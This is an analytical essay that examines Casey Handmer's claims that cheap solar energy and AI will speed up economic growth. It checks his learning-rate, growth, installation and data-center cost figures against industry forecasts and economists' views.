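# Casey Handmer on AI, solar energy and economic growth

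## Who is Casey Handmer, and why does he expect cheap energy to speed up growth?

Casey Handmer is a physicist and the founder of Terraform Industries, which makes synthetic natural gas from sunlight and air. He argues that solar power is becoming cheap enough to replace nearly every other source of energy, and that the world economy will grow much faster as a result. He has held some version of this view for years. Lynagh (2021) pointed to a position Handmer took in 2019 and found him more bullish two years later. Advanced AI later became a larger part of his thinking, but the energy argument is older and does not depend on it.

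Handmer studied physics and mathematics at the University of Sydney, then worked on gravitational waves at Caltech, where he earned a PhD in 2015. According to a biography from the Sloan Film Summit, he left academia on the day physicists first detected such waves directly. He joined Hyperloop One, a startup that wanted to send passenger pods through near-vacuum tubes, and then spent about four years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. His work there included satellite navigation and Mars mapping, according to XPRIZE's *Dr. Casey Handmer*. He told McKenzie in *Energy economics and rocket science with Casey Handmer* (2024) that the laboratory formally reprimanded him five times. His published research is in optics and numerical relativity. He discusses energy and growth on his blog, in long podcast interviews and in posts on X.

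Handmer has a financial stake in the argument. His company, Terraform, uses solar electricity to make hydrogen and to capture carbon dioxide from the air, then combines the two into methane, the main component of natural gas. In *Casey Handmer*, Hsu quotes the company as saying that a March 2024 demonstration produced pipeline-grade gas, with hydrogen at under $2.50 a kilogram and carbon dioxide at under $250 a ton. Handmer told McKenzie that the company could make money at the solar prices of the time and that further reductions "just help our business". He has since started a second venture, in solar-powered desalination, which he discussed on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He gains if solar gets cheaper and if investors and engineers believe that it will, which is a good reason to check his numbers, though it doesn't make him wrong.

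### The learning rate

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts of power. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor, and a terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts. A solar panel's rating is its output in full sun, and its average output over a year is far lower because of nights and clouds. The world's panels generated 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026). That is an average of 0.32 TW from panels whose combined rating averaged roughly 2.6 TW over the year, a capacity factor (average output divided by maximum output) of about 12%.

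Handmer's case starts from the learning rate, the percentage by which a product's cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If the learning rate is r, then after n doublings

cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^n

If the learning rate r is 40%, a panel that costs 10 cents a watt will cost 6 cents after one doubling, 3.6 after two and about 2.2 after three. If r is 20%, it will still cost 5.1 cents after three doublings. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2020) calculated that if the world produced five thousand times as much solar energy, the cost would be about 15 times lower at a 20% learning rate and about 75 times lower at 30%.

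Much therefore depends on r, and estimates of it vary. Handmer (2023), in *Radical Energy Abundance*, gave "a consistent 30-40% since 1970". In an August 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *China is killing the US on energy*, he used 43%. Reflective Disequilibrium gives 20% or more over the long run, and 30–40% only in the more recent data. Handmer's own history of the industry fits Reflective Disequilibrium's figures better than it fits a consistent rate. He told McKenzie that the rate almost doubled around 2009, when solar manufacturers grew large enough to need their own silicon refineries and stopped relying on the chip industry's reject silicon. He also rightly called the learning rate a curve fit, since nothing guarantees that costs will keep falling at the same rate over the next ten doublings.

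### *Radical Energy Abundance*

The 2023 essay begins with a feedback loop in which cheaper solar panels attract more buyers, and the revenue funds more production and better processes, which make panels cheaper again. Handmer concedes that the loop would stop if the market saturated, so his argument depends on very large unmet demand. He estimates that demand at roughly 30 TW for solar electricity and 400 TW for synthetic fuel, compared with production of about 450 GW in 2023. More than nine tenths of it is for synthetic fuel, the kind of product Terraform wants to sell. If synthetic fuel never becomes cheaper than drilled fuel, the remaining 30 TW is still ten times today's installed solar capacity, but that is much more ordinary growth.

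He then asks how cheap an array could get. His minimal design is a layer of silicon 50 micrometers thick on 100 micrometers of plastic, plus cables and the cost of laying it out. He expects an installed cost of $30,000 per megawatt within 15 years, about a tenth of the cheapest price in 2023. By the formula, a tenfold fall at a learning rate of 35% needs a little over five doublings of cumulative production, or about 40 times as much. At 20%, it needs more than ten doublings, or over a thousand times as much.

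Cheap electricity alone would not be enough, because most energy use is not electric. Reflective Disequilibrium puts electricity's share at about a fifth, while Patel puts it at a third for modern economies. The rest is mostly fuel. Handmer argues that once solar power costs less than $10 per megawatt-hour at the array, making hydrocarbons from air and water becomes cheaper than drilling for them. He expects fuel prices to fall to around $1 a gallon and any sunny country to make its own fuel.

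Handmer blames scarce energy for slow growth since 1973. Until then, he argues, energy use kept rising and investors could easily price long-lived projects that needed a lot of it. Then oil became scarce, growth moved into computing and services, which use little energy, and the world economy grew only 2–3% a year. If energy becomes abundant again, he expects growth "to at least double to 6%/year", tripling the world economy by 2042. He also expects solar to supply more than 95% of humanity's energy by then. He calls the growth figure conservative.

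The compounding is correct, since 1.06^19 is about 3.0. Ordinary growth of 2.5% would multiply the economy by only 1.6 over the same 19 years, so Handmer is forecasting a world nearly twice as rich in 2042 as it would otherwise be. He supports the 6% rate only with the claim that more people using more energy will lift every sector, and the essay contains no model or calculation that produces it.

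AI has a small part in all this. The essay mentions it as a source of demand for electricity, since data centers will need "a lot of silicon out in the desert", and again in a passing remark about trillions of AIs helping people with terraforming and interstellar travel once their physical needs are met. It does not include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, among the causes of the 6%. It closes with a list of things that will stay scarce however cheap energy gets, including algorithms, organizational capacity and cognition, which seems at odds with the trillions of AIs. A post on the forum LessWrong that linked to *Radical Energy Abundance* in November 2023 was titled "Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI".

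### Does cheap energy cause growth?

Economies spend only a small part of their income on energy. *Energy Economics and Policy* (2025), a Boston University teaching module, gives about 7% of GDP for the United States, and Majkut (2025) notes that this share is shrinking because of better efficiency and the growth of digital services. If energy became free overnight, the direct saving would be a one-time gain of around 7% of GDP, a little more than one year of growth at Handmer's rate. For his forecast to hold, the economy of 2042 must be almost 90% larger than it would otherwise be, and nearly all of that increase has to come from things people don't do now but would do with cheap energy.

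Handmer suggests that cheap energy could make possible desalinated water for dry farmland, mass-market supersonic flight, and aluminum cheap enough for bridges. Aviation is his most concrete case. He told McKenzie that fuel prices rose five- to tenfold from about 1971, and that nobody could then justify investing in faster aircraft that airlines might be unable to afford to fly. This is plausible for aircraft, but few industries burn as much fuel per dollar of sales, and the slowdown in growth also affected many industries that burn far less.

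Economists have other explanations for the slowdown. Robert Gordon blames the fading of one-time gains from electrification, the car and indoor plumbing. Others point to slower progress in schooling, or to the movement of workers into services, where productivity is hard to raise. The timing also fits Handmer's explanation poorly. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, but US productivity growth stayed slow for roughly another decade. More recently, the United States went from exporting almost no liquefied natural gas before 2016 to being, as Majkut describes, the world's leading exporter, but its growth stayed far below 6%.

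In the Patel interview, Handmer explained energy's small share of GDP by comparing oil with food. He said people consume about 100 times as much energy in the form of oil as in the form of food, and gasoline costs about a hundredth as much per joule as the cheapest food. At food prices, the world's oil would cost $800 trillion a year instead of about $8 trillion. Nobody thinks the economy is worse off for paying less, so on this view a small share of GDP is a sign of a very good energy source. Patel added that oil is perhaps 1% of GDP, yet losing it in the oil shocks caused double-digit falls in output. Both of Patel's figures look off (Handmer's $8 trillion is nearer 7% of world output, and US GDP fell by about 3% in the recession that followed the 1973 shock), but the direction is right. Similarly, according to the Boston University module, the other 93% of the economy would collapse without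 energy.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers that energy is unimportant because it is cheap. It doesn't justify Handmer's 6% figure, though, because an economy can depend on energy without being held back by a shortage of it. A city can't survive without water, but doubling an already adequate supply would not double its wealth. The benefit of more energy therefore depends on who is short of it. Handmer says that half the world's population lives with oil scarcity, and for those people cheap local fuel could plausibly raise growth a lot. The case is much weaker for a country that already has plenty of gas. He also correctly observes that carbon dioxide emissions track wealth closely, but this is partly because rich people can afford more energy.

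### The forecasts against the installations

Solar growth has slowed sharply since the essay appeared. Handmer described production as growing 40–50% a year. The market grew 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to GreentechLead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*. Forecasters expect it to shrink in 2026. In June, SolarPower Europe predicted 612 GW for the year. The International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts 547 GW, down from its count of 634 GW for 2025, according to Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026). BloombergNEF, a research firm, now expects 556 GW, down from the 649 GW it forecast in August. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) counts this as the firm's third downgrade of the year.

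| Year | 450 GW in 2023, growing 40% a year | The same, growing 50% a year | Installed or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 630 GW | 675 GW | about 590 GW |
| 2025 | 882 GW | 1,013 GW | 634–664 GW |
| 2026 | 1,235 GW | 1,519 GW | 547–612 GW (forecast) |

Handmer gave 40–50% as the current rate and did not promise that it would hold every year. But he based his 2042 forecast on "current trends", and in August 2025 he told Patel that people who expected solar demand to saturate were wrong and that adoption was accelerating. The figures for 2025 and 2026 contradict him.

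The cause is mostly China, which accounted for 57% of installations in 2025. China now requires solar producers to sell on the open market, at far lower prices than they used to get, and BloombergNEF expects Chinese installations to drop from 383 GW to 243 GW. Øvrebø adds that several larger markets are reaching saturation, with more hours in which solar plants have to switch off to avoid overloading the grid. Saturation is the only condition Handmer named under which his loop could fail. His remark that developers "cannot get enough" panels is also out of date. IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) describes persistent overcapacity in Chinese factories and module prices down by more than 60%, though some of that fall probably comes from thin margins rather than cheaper manufacturing.

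The cost side of his argument has held up better. Kizhakedath (2026), in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*, reports that costs for large projects fell for the fifteenth straight year. Solar also led the growth in world energy supply in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*, which reports about 110 GW of new battery storage that year. Handmer expects batteries to absorb the midday surplus, and forecasters expect solar installations to grow again from 2027. But costs fall more slowly when production grows more slowly. He told Patel that production doubles every two to two and a half years. On current forecasts, the world's cumulative total will take four to five years to double. Even at his learning rate of 43% per doubling, costs would then fall by 11 or 12% a year, rather than the 15–20% he spoke of.

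Handmer also expected solar to reach about 10 TW and become the world's dominant energy source around 2033. If he meant the rated capacity of the panels, SolarPower Europe's forecast comes close. It predicts 6.6 TW by 2030, with 864 GW added that year, and at that rate capacity would be a little over 9 TW at the end of 2033. At the rate of additions given in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026), capacity would not reach 10 TW until about 2037. But 10 TW of panels at a 12% capacity factor would yield only 1.2 TW on average, about a third of the electricity the world uses today, which is too little to make solar the dominant energy source. If he meant 10 TW of average output, the world would need more than 80 TW of panels.

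The 2042 forecast is harder to rule out. Solar supplies about 9% of the world's electricity, so perhaps 2 or 3% of its energy, while fossil fuels still supply over 80%. To supply 95% of the world's energy by 2042, solar output would have to grow 22–26% a year faster than total energy use. Installed solar capacity has recently grown faster than that, tripling in four years, or about 32% a year. SolarPower Europe's forecast implies growth of about 17% a year for the rest of this decade. If that forecast is right, solar would have to outpace total energy use by about 24–30% a year for the twelve years after 2030, starting from a base more than twice today's.

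## How soon does he expect advanced AI, and how much growth from it?

Handmer does not appear to have published a date for AGI. Neither *Radical Energy Abundance* nor his August 2025 interview with Patel includes one, though the interview's title is about whether China will "win AGI". In the 2023 essay he wrote that solar power would run "the first non-human intelligence we have encountered since the extinction of the Neanderthals", but he didn't say when. In 2024 he estimated that demand from AI could cover the Earth in solar panels in about 20 years, which is a forecast about construction rather than AI capability.

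Handmer leaves predictions about the pace of AI to other people. When Patel asked how quickly new data centers would switch to solar, he replied that chips would set the pace, and that how fast the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could expand was "a question for you, not for me". Patel then cited *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, and said the world had the equivalent of about 10 million H100s and would have 100 million by 2028. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that draws about 700 watts. Handmer allowed a kilowatt per chip, which gives 100 GW, and said that this "sounds roughly right". This is the closest he comes to predicting the size of the AI industry, though he may have been endorsing only the multiplication and not the forecast.

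Later Patel asked what 2035 would look like "if we've got AGI". Handmer described how little material a thinking machine needs, and neither accepted nor disputed the date. He also isn't certain that the boom will last. He said a bank might hesitate to finance a new turbine factory partly because "the AI bubble" could burst before the factory paid off.

Other forecasters do give dates. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that the AI Futures Model predicts fully automated coders by 2031 and that the forecasting site Metaculus puts "strong AGI" in 2033. Some of the foundation's scholars think that systems such as Claude Code already qualify as AGI on a loose definition. Nothing Handmer has said conflicts with any of these views, so it's unclear whether he expects advanced AI earlier or later than they do.

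### Removing a constraint

Handmer argues from history that AI will bring growth. He told Patel that each industrial revolution found a way around some constraint. Before the first, an economy could do only as much mechanical work as its people and horses could fuel by eating. Engines ran on coal and oil instead, and he says 99% of the energy people use today bypasses their stomachs. In his account, AI similarly gets around the limits on human thinking, which writing, printing, computers and the internet had already loosened somewhat. He also counts the credit card, which spares a shopkeeper from having to find out whether to trust a stranger.

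Patel said that employers around the world pay about $60 trillion a year in wages, so AI that could do all human work should be worth at least that much, provided that someone can build and run enough of it. Handmer agreed that this was a lower bound and compared AI to the earthmoving machines made by Caterpillar. An estimate that capped the company's value at the wages of the men with wheelbarrows it would replace would have been far too low, because people with excavators dig canals and mines that nobody would attempt by hand.

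The comparison works well for benefits but much less well for revenue. A builder buys an excavator because it costs less than the wages it saves, and the manufacturer receives only the price. Food, Handmer's own example, is similar. He said we would now "giggle" at the idea that a country's food output determines its economic power, and farming is only about 4% of world output. If thinking becomes like food, it will be plentiful and still essential, but few people will get rich selling it.

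History is also a poor guide to how fast the economy will grow. British output per person grew by less than 1% a year for most of the first half-century of the Industrial Revolution, even though engines were removing one of the most basic constraints. So the argument gives a reason to expect more growth from AI, but it can't be used to estimate whether AI will add one percentage point or thirty.

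Patel's proviso about building enough AI matters a great deal. Handmer treated a megawatt of H100s, about a thousand chips, as equal to 1,000 people. At that rate, the 100 GW in Patel's figures for 2028 would equal 100 million people, or less than 3% of the world's workforce of roughly 3.6 billion. If the chips ran 168 hours a week instead of 40, they would do the work of about 420 million people. At the average wage implied by Patel's total, around $17,000 a year, that work is worth $7 trillion, which is less than an eighth of the supposed lower bound, even if the software were already as good as a person.

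The number of chips equivalent to one person is also very uncertain. In 2024 Handmer equated one brain with about 1,000 H100s. At that rate, the same 100 GW would add only 100,000 people, before counting the longer hours that chips can work. He also made a mistake when he converted the 2025 figure into land. He said an acre of solar panels supports a thousand people's worth of thinking, but by his own estimate of about ten acres per megawatt, it supports 100. Patel's further estimate of 50,000 minds per acre, which assumes chips as efficient as brains, is therefore also ten times too high.

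### Cheap thinking and GDP

Handmer thinks competition will decide how much AI companies can charge. While an AI and a person can both do the same job, the company can charge close to the person's salary. But if a new kind of work appears that suits AI far better than people, the labs will mainly compete with each other, and the price will fall to "a small multiple" of the cost of running the model. He offered this as a guess. His example was an AI that matched a researcher on $200,000 a year. It would be worth far more than $200,000, since anyone can copy its output, but it might sell for little more than the cost of the extra chips. The service would become drastically cheaper while its total value to the economy rose.

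If Handmer is right, the labs' revenue is a bad measure of AI's benefits. Patel pointed out that OpenAI was earning $10–20 billion a year at the time, less than McDonald's. On Handmer's view, low revenue could mean either that the models aren't very useful yet or that customers are keeping most of the benefit, and revenue alone doesn't show which.

The conversation then turned to GDP, where Patel made the main argument, crediting it to James Bradbury, an AI researcher, and Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist. Economists already have trouble counting the benefits of free internet services, because GDP records what people pay. A data center full of geniuses would appear in GDP only as chips and electricity going in and cheap tokens (the units of text a model produces) coming out. If those tokens replaced expensive human work, GDP in current dollars might even fall while people became better off.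 Patel suggested that in the long run energy use might be a better measure of the size of a civilization. Handmer compared AI to oil, which is also worth far more to the economy than people pay for it. The podcast's chapter heading, that GDP is "broken" and AGI's true value "must" be measured in energy, is a stronger claim than either of them made.

The problem with GDP is real but smaller than this suggests. Suppose a company replaces the $200,000 researcher with an AI that costs $2,000. It now has $198,000 to spend on something else or pass on to its owners or customers, and GDP in current dollars falls only if nobody spends that money. Real GDP, which adjusts for prices, should go up. It can still understate the gain by a lot, because statisticians may record the company as buying less research when it is buying the same research for less.

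Energy use has worse problems as a measure of growth. Patel said that an H100 does about as many calculations as a human brain but needs 50 times the power. If engineers closed that gap, the same amount of thinking would use 98% less energy, and by this measure the civilization doing it would have shrunk. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale in the United States, which uses about as much energy as it did in 2000 even though its real GDP has grown by more than half. World energy use has grown by only 1–2% a year over the past decade, more slowly than world GDP, so measuring growth by energy use would put recent growth even further from Handmer's forecast.

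### 6% and the other forecasts

Handmer has given no growth rate for AI. His 2023 figure of 6% a year is based on cheap energy, though he added that growth "could easily be much more". In 2024 he calculated that the world economy would grow sixfold in 20 years, or about 9.5% a year, if synthetic fuel let everyone on Earth use as much oil as Texans do and incomes rose to Texan levels as a result. Like the 6% figure, this assumes that using more energy makes people rich.

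Even this is far below explosive growth, in which world output grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate.

| Growth per year | Time to double | World economy in 2042, if 2023 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (ordinary growth) | 28 years | 1.6 |
| 6% (Handmer, 2023) | 12 years | 3 |
| 9.5% (Handmer, 2024) | 8 years | 5.6 |
| 20% | 4 years | 32 |
| 30% (explosive growth) | 2.6 years | 146 |

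The 20% row comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI. According to *Eureka all day long*, annual growth in the model passes 20% once AI can automate about a third of tasks, and then keeps rising. Early profits from automation pay for more research into chips and software, which automates more tasks and brings in more profit. Epoch's Mr. Ho calls the model "definitely wrong" but finds it hard to say where. Economists think it overestimates how much companies will invest in research when so much of the benefit goes to others. People at AI companies have told him that it underestimates what happens once AI can improve itself.

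Handmer's view of prices supports the economists on this point. If competition keeps prices near cost, the labs capture little of the value they create and have less to spend on further research. Cheap AI spreads the gains widely, but it could slow the loop that is supposed to produce 20% growth, unless investors keep funding the research in advance.

Some forecasters at the same organization expect much less growth. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Ege Erdil's median estimate is that US growth will not exceed 5% a year for another 30 to 35 years or more, until around 2055–2060. Handmer's 6% is an average for the whole world starting in 2023, so his forecast requires such growth decades before Erdil expects it even in the United States. World output has grown by about 3% a year since Handmer wrote, so to triple by 2042 it would now have to grow by about 6.5% a year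 from 2027 on.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones falls between these positions. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he describes one future in which AI merely keeps ordinary growth going, as earlier technologies did, and another of "endless abundance". He says of the second that "we're kind of on that path". But he also thinks that most jobs other than software engineering include parts that are very hard or impossible to automate.

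### The bottleneck objection

The main objection to rapid growth from AI is that those parts are bottlenecks, meaning tasks or inputs that nobody can speed up and that limit everything depending on them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He compares production to a chain with weak links and argues that growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of them.

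The strict version of this is easy to write down. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Even if AI did a third of the work instantly, the whole process would be at most 1.5 times as fast. That one-time gain would sustain 20% growth for a little over two years, which is why growth in Epoch's model depends on the automated share continuing to rise.

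The objection weakens the case for explosive growth much more than the case for Handmer's 6%. By 2042 his forecast requires an economy about 1.9 times as large as ordinary growth would produce. Under the strict formula, AI could supply that difference by doing 47% of all work, provided that the people it displaced moved into the remaining tasks. Explosive growth over the same period requires an economy about 90 times as large as ordinary growth would produce, so AI would have to do 99% of all work. Someone who takes bottlenecks very seriously can still consider 6% growth possible, but the formula doesn't show that it is likely by 2042.

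Handmer's best answer to the objection is his history of constraints. Hauling was once limited by how fast horses could digest food. Engines removed that limit by replacing the horses, and AI might similarly let people redesign a process to leave out the slow human step. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that the tasks in today's jobs are fixed, but the redesign takes time. American factories could buy electric motors from the 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David showed that the large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around the motors.

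Handmer argues that money can overcome shortages of physical inputs. Patel recalled that memory-chip makers had refused to expand production for AI but later expanded it, and Handmer interpreted a supplier's "we can't do it" as "write me a check". He also cited Henry Kaiser, whose wartime shipyards ran short of steel until his company built its own steel mill and started mining. The argument is convincing for goods that factories can make, and cheap solar power, if it arrives, would remove another physical limit.

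It doesn't help with human bottlenecks such as the one in Jones's example, and Handmer concedes several of them in his 2023 essay. Besides organizational capacity, he expects time, attention and housing to stay scarce. Housing takes about a third of a typical American household's spending, and he calls its scarcity "completely self-inflicted", meaning that it isn't caused by a lack of energy or intelligence.

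In the interview, Handmer said that the United States could build a complete solar supply chain in two years or less. Patel objected that many of his predictions describe what a country could do with the urgency of the Second World War, or with Elon Musk running the government. "He was for a brief period," Handmer said. Patel repeated that he was asking what was likely without such urgency. Handmer replied that Musk's own AI company was concentrating on chips because they were the real bottleneck.

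## Why does he think solar power will run AI?

Handmer thinks solar will run AI because it can grow faster than any other source of electricity, and the hyperscalers, the few companies that build the largest data centers, need a great deal of electricity soon. He told Patel that they "are not power cost sensitive. They are power availability sensitive." A company loses money every day its scarce AI chips sit without power, so he thinks the hyperscalers would pay almost any price for electricity.

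In his 2024 essay *How to Feed the AIs*, Handmer wrote that a data center costs about $50 for each watt of power it draws, while enough solar panels and batteries to run it day and night cost less than $4 per watt. He expected that by 2028 about $4 would buy a doubly redundant system. A one-gigawatt site would cost around $60 billion in all. Because the power plant is such a small part of the total, the owner can afford to overbuild, installing more panels than average demand requires so that the chips keep running through bad weather.

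In the interview, he supposed that a $100 subscription costs a dollar to serve, ten cents of which is electricity. If electricity became a hundred times more expensive, he said, the bill would rise only to about $110. The arithmetic is right, but he assumes that an AI lab spends 1% of its revenue on serving customers. If the lab spent half, and electricity were still a tenth of that, electricity would be $5 of the $100, and a hundredfold increase would add about $500. But switching to solar today would only roughly double a data center's electricity costs, which would add about $5.

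Developers do seem to have the priorities he describes. In *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 report from the research firm Cleanview, Thomas estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10–12 million a year per megawatt. A one-gigawatt data center that opens a year late therefore forgoes $10–12 billion in revenue, and developers accept inefficient generators to avoid that loss.

### Turbines, wires and batteries

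Handmer thought gas could supply one gigawatt of new data centers a year indefinitely, but not 50 or 100. Musk's company xAI could power its first Memphis site with rented turbines, he said, because a gas line ran nearby and enough turbines were available "once, maybe twice". At 50 or 100 gigawatts a year, developers would run short of turbines, transformers and grid capacity, and would bid against households for electricity. He said buyers had already reserved turbine production until about 2030.

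Patel asked why turbine makers wouldn't expand, as solar manufacturers do. Handmer answered that a new turbine factory takes three to five years to pay anything back and then has to run near capacity for 20 years, while competing with solar panels and batteries that keep getting cheaper. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025) compares today's mass-market panels and batteries to the mass-market microprocessors that met the demand for large-scale computing in the 1980s.

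The shortage Handmer described is real. BloombergNEF expects US data centers to need 106 GW of new power by 2035, and Energy Connects' *Supply Crunch Threatens US Need for 106 Gigawatts of New Power* (2026) reports rising turbine costs and supply bottlenecks. According to Thomas, the large, efficient turbines that utilities prefer are mostly unavailable. But developers have responded by ordering other machines that run on gas, including truck-mounted generators, turbines derived from jet engines, refurbished industrial units and fuel cells. One developer placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant. Caterpillar has a third of the market.

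This is awkward for Handmer, because he thinks a supplier who refuses to expand will expand if someone pays, and developers paid for gas engines too. He expected their indifference to cost to lead them to solar, but it also made them willing to run machines that waste fuel.

How long this can last depends on how fast AI grows. BloombergNEF's forecast works out to about 11 GW a year, far below the 50–100 GW at which Handmer was confident that gas would fail. If the world adds 90 GW of AI chips by 2028, as in Patel's figures, which Handmer accepted, the shortage will be much worse.

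Handmer's answer to the shortage of power lines is batteries. A power line moves electricity from places where it is cheap to places where it is expensive, while a battery stores it when it is cheap and releases it when it is expensive. Both make money from price differences, so they compete. The grid's biggest lines and substations reach full use only at rare peaks, while a battery might work 300 days a year. As batteries take the profitable hours, utilities have to recover rising maintenance costs while carrying less electricity. Handmer therefore expects electricity to travel much shorter distances and very large users to build their own power plants. He admitted that every forecaster he respects in this area disagrees with him.

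Batteries can replace power lines for a few hours much more easily than for a few weeks. One day's storage will carry midday power into the evening, but it won't help much in a cloudy week in January. Vernon, an engineer and blogger who is generally enthusiastic about solar, writes that it "still needs storage cheap enough to move energy between seasons", and his startup is trying to build it. Meanwhile, data centers are buying batteries without buying solar. A July satellite image showed 720 Tesla Megapacks at xAI's gas-powered Memphis hub, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. They would hold about 2.9 gigawatt-hours in total if each holds four megawatt-hours, as Handmer assumes.

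### The one-megawatt design

Handmer gave Patel a simple design for an off-grid data center, one not connected to the public electricity grid, starting with a single rack of chips that draws one megawatt. Solar panels in Texas average about 25% of their rated output, so 4 MW of panels would produce one megawatt on average. He multiplies this by 2.5 to get through bad weather, which gives 10 MW. He adds enough batteries to run the rack for 24 hours, which takes six Megapacks, each about a truckload. He allows one acre per megawatt of panels.

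| | For 1 MW of computing | For 5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 10 MW | 50 GW |
| Batteries | 24 MWh | 120 GWh |
| Land, by Handmer's estimate | 10 acres | 50,000 acres |
| Land, at measured densities | 28–42 acres | 140,000–210,000 acres |

The system can run through cloudy weather mainly because it has more panels than it needs on an average day. On such a day 10 MW of panels produce 60 megawatt-hours and the rack needs 24, so the batteries start to run down only when a day's output falls below 40% of the average. In a long dark spell the operator can also slow the chips slightly, which saves a lot of power for a small loss of computing. Since forecasters can predict bad weather, Handmer would cut power use by 5% for several days beforehand rather than by half on the worst day.

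He says the design achieves "four nines", meaning it runs 99.99% of the time, which allows 53 minutes of lost operation a year. His own example had five hours of curtailment a year, which is 99.94%, or three nines. The difference hardly matters for training a model, but it affects the overbuild, because the last few hours of reliability need the most extra panels.

The land estimate is much too low. An acre is 4,047 square meters, and panels with 25% efficiency produce about 250 watts per square meter in full sun, so an acre holds a megawatt only if there are no gaps between panels for access or to keep them from shading each other. Mark and Greta Bolinger of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory measured US solar plants in 2022 and found a median of about 2.8 acres per megawatt for fixed panels and 4.2 for panels that follow the sun. Handmer's 2024 essay gave a more realistic 20,000 acres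 for one gigawatt, twice his 2025 figure. Panels laid flat on the ground could come closer to one acre per megawatt, but they lose the most output in winter, when this design has the least power to spare.

A 5 GW data center built this way would need about 50 GW of panels, roughly as much solar as the United States will add in all of 2026 (about 51 GW, according to a July outlook by S&P Global (2026)). Handmer doubts that panel supply will ever delay a project, since dozens of manufacturers compete to make them. He is probably right about the manufacturing, because Chinese factories are running below capacity. Installing 50 GW on one site could be harder, and Patel wondered who would hire 30,000 people to do it in a desert when they could buy 50 gas turbines.

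### What would it cost?

Handmer said panels cost 8 cents a watt before tariffs and that everything else in a solar plant should cost less than the panels, which implies a finished price below 16 cents a watt. Patel objected that the usual figure was a dollar, and US developers pay about that or more. A commenter on the blog Splitting Infinity who works in solar project finance reported quotes of 30 cents for panels and $1.10–1.20 for a large finished plant. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) uses $1.12. Google's Steel River project in Arkansas may cost more. E&E News' *Google’s $3.5B solar project pushes US into new territory* describes 1,600 MW of panels plus batteries in the first two phases, which comes to about $2.20 a watt if the $3.5 billion covers only those phases.

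The blog's author replied that Handmer and the developers were partly talking about different things. Much of the developers' cost is permits and grid equipment, some of which an off-grid plant could avoid. That is fair, but the author had in mind a chemical plant that runs only during daylight, and a data center also needs power at night.

In his 2024 essay, Handmer puts solar's learning rate at 44%, close to the 43% he gave Patel. Both figures are near the rate of about 40% that the solar industry's technology roadmap (ITRPV) gives for panel prices since 2006, but well above its rate of about 25% since 1976.

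The choice of rate matters less for US data centers than it seems, because it applies to the panels, which make up only about a quarter of the finished price the commenter gave. If the panels were free, a $1.15 plant would still cost 85 cents. Handmer also needs the rest of the plant to get about ten times cheaper, but the commenter says installation costs are rising with wages.

S&P Global compared gas with solar for a hypothetical 627 MW data center opening in West Texas in 2028. The solar version has 2,705 MW of panels and about 14 hours of battery storage, so it is less reliable than Handmer's design and would not keep running through several dark days in a row.

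| | Gas plant | Solar and batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over 20 years | $2.9 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Cost per megawatt-hour | $61 | $130 |

The panels and batteries alone cost almost $8 per watt of computing, twice the figure in *How to Feed the AIs*. Handmer's own design would cost about $16 per watt at the same prices, $11 for panels and $5 for batteries. That is a third of what he says the data center costs, though he had promised less than a tenth. For gas, he recalled that the spinning parts of a turbine alone cost $35 per megawatt-hour, but at S&P's price the entire plant, financed at 8% over 20 years, costs about $29 per megawatt-hour before fuel.

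Even so, these prices don't refute his central claim. In S&P's comparison, solar costs $3.3 billion more than gas, and by Thomas's estimate a data center of that size brings in $6–7.5 billion a year. If solar let it open six months sooner, the extra revenue would roughly cover the difference. With Handmer's more reliable design, it would have to open about a year sooner. North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* says an off-grid solar plant can take as little as 12 to 18 months, compared with at least three years for a new gas plant and five or more for a grid connection. If those were the only options, the earlier opening would make up for solar's higher cost.

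But generators on trucks can be running sooner than any of them. Musk built Colossus 1, the xAI site in Memphis, in a few months with mobile turbines, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a Virginia data center that trucked in eight turbines after the local utility said a connection would take many years.

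### Backup generators, land and permits

Patel raised a cheaper design by Vernon, in which diesel generators or something similar supply 10% of the power in winter and the owner needs 60% fewer panels. In Handmer's design this would cut the panels from 10 MW to 4 MW, which removes the whole overbuild and saves nearly $7 million per megawatt at US prices. Handmer didn't dispute this, and said that anyone with a year of sunlight data can simulate different mixes of panels, batteries and generators, and that many come out about equally good. But when a paper with the company Scale Microgrids proposed 90% solar and 10% gas, he was in the minority in thinking solar could supply all the power.

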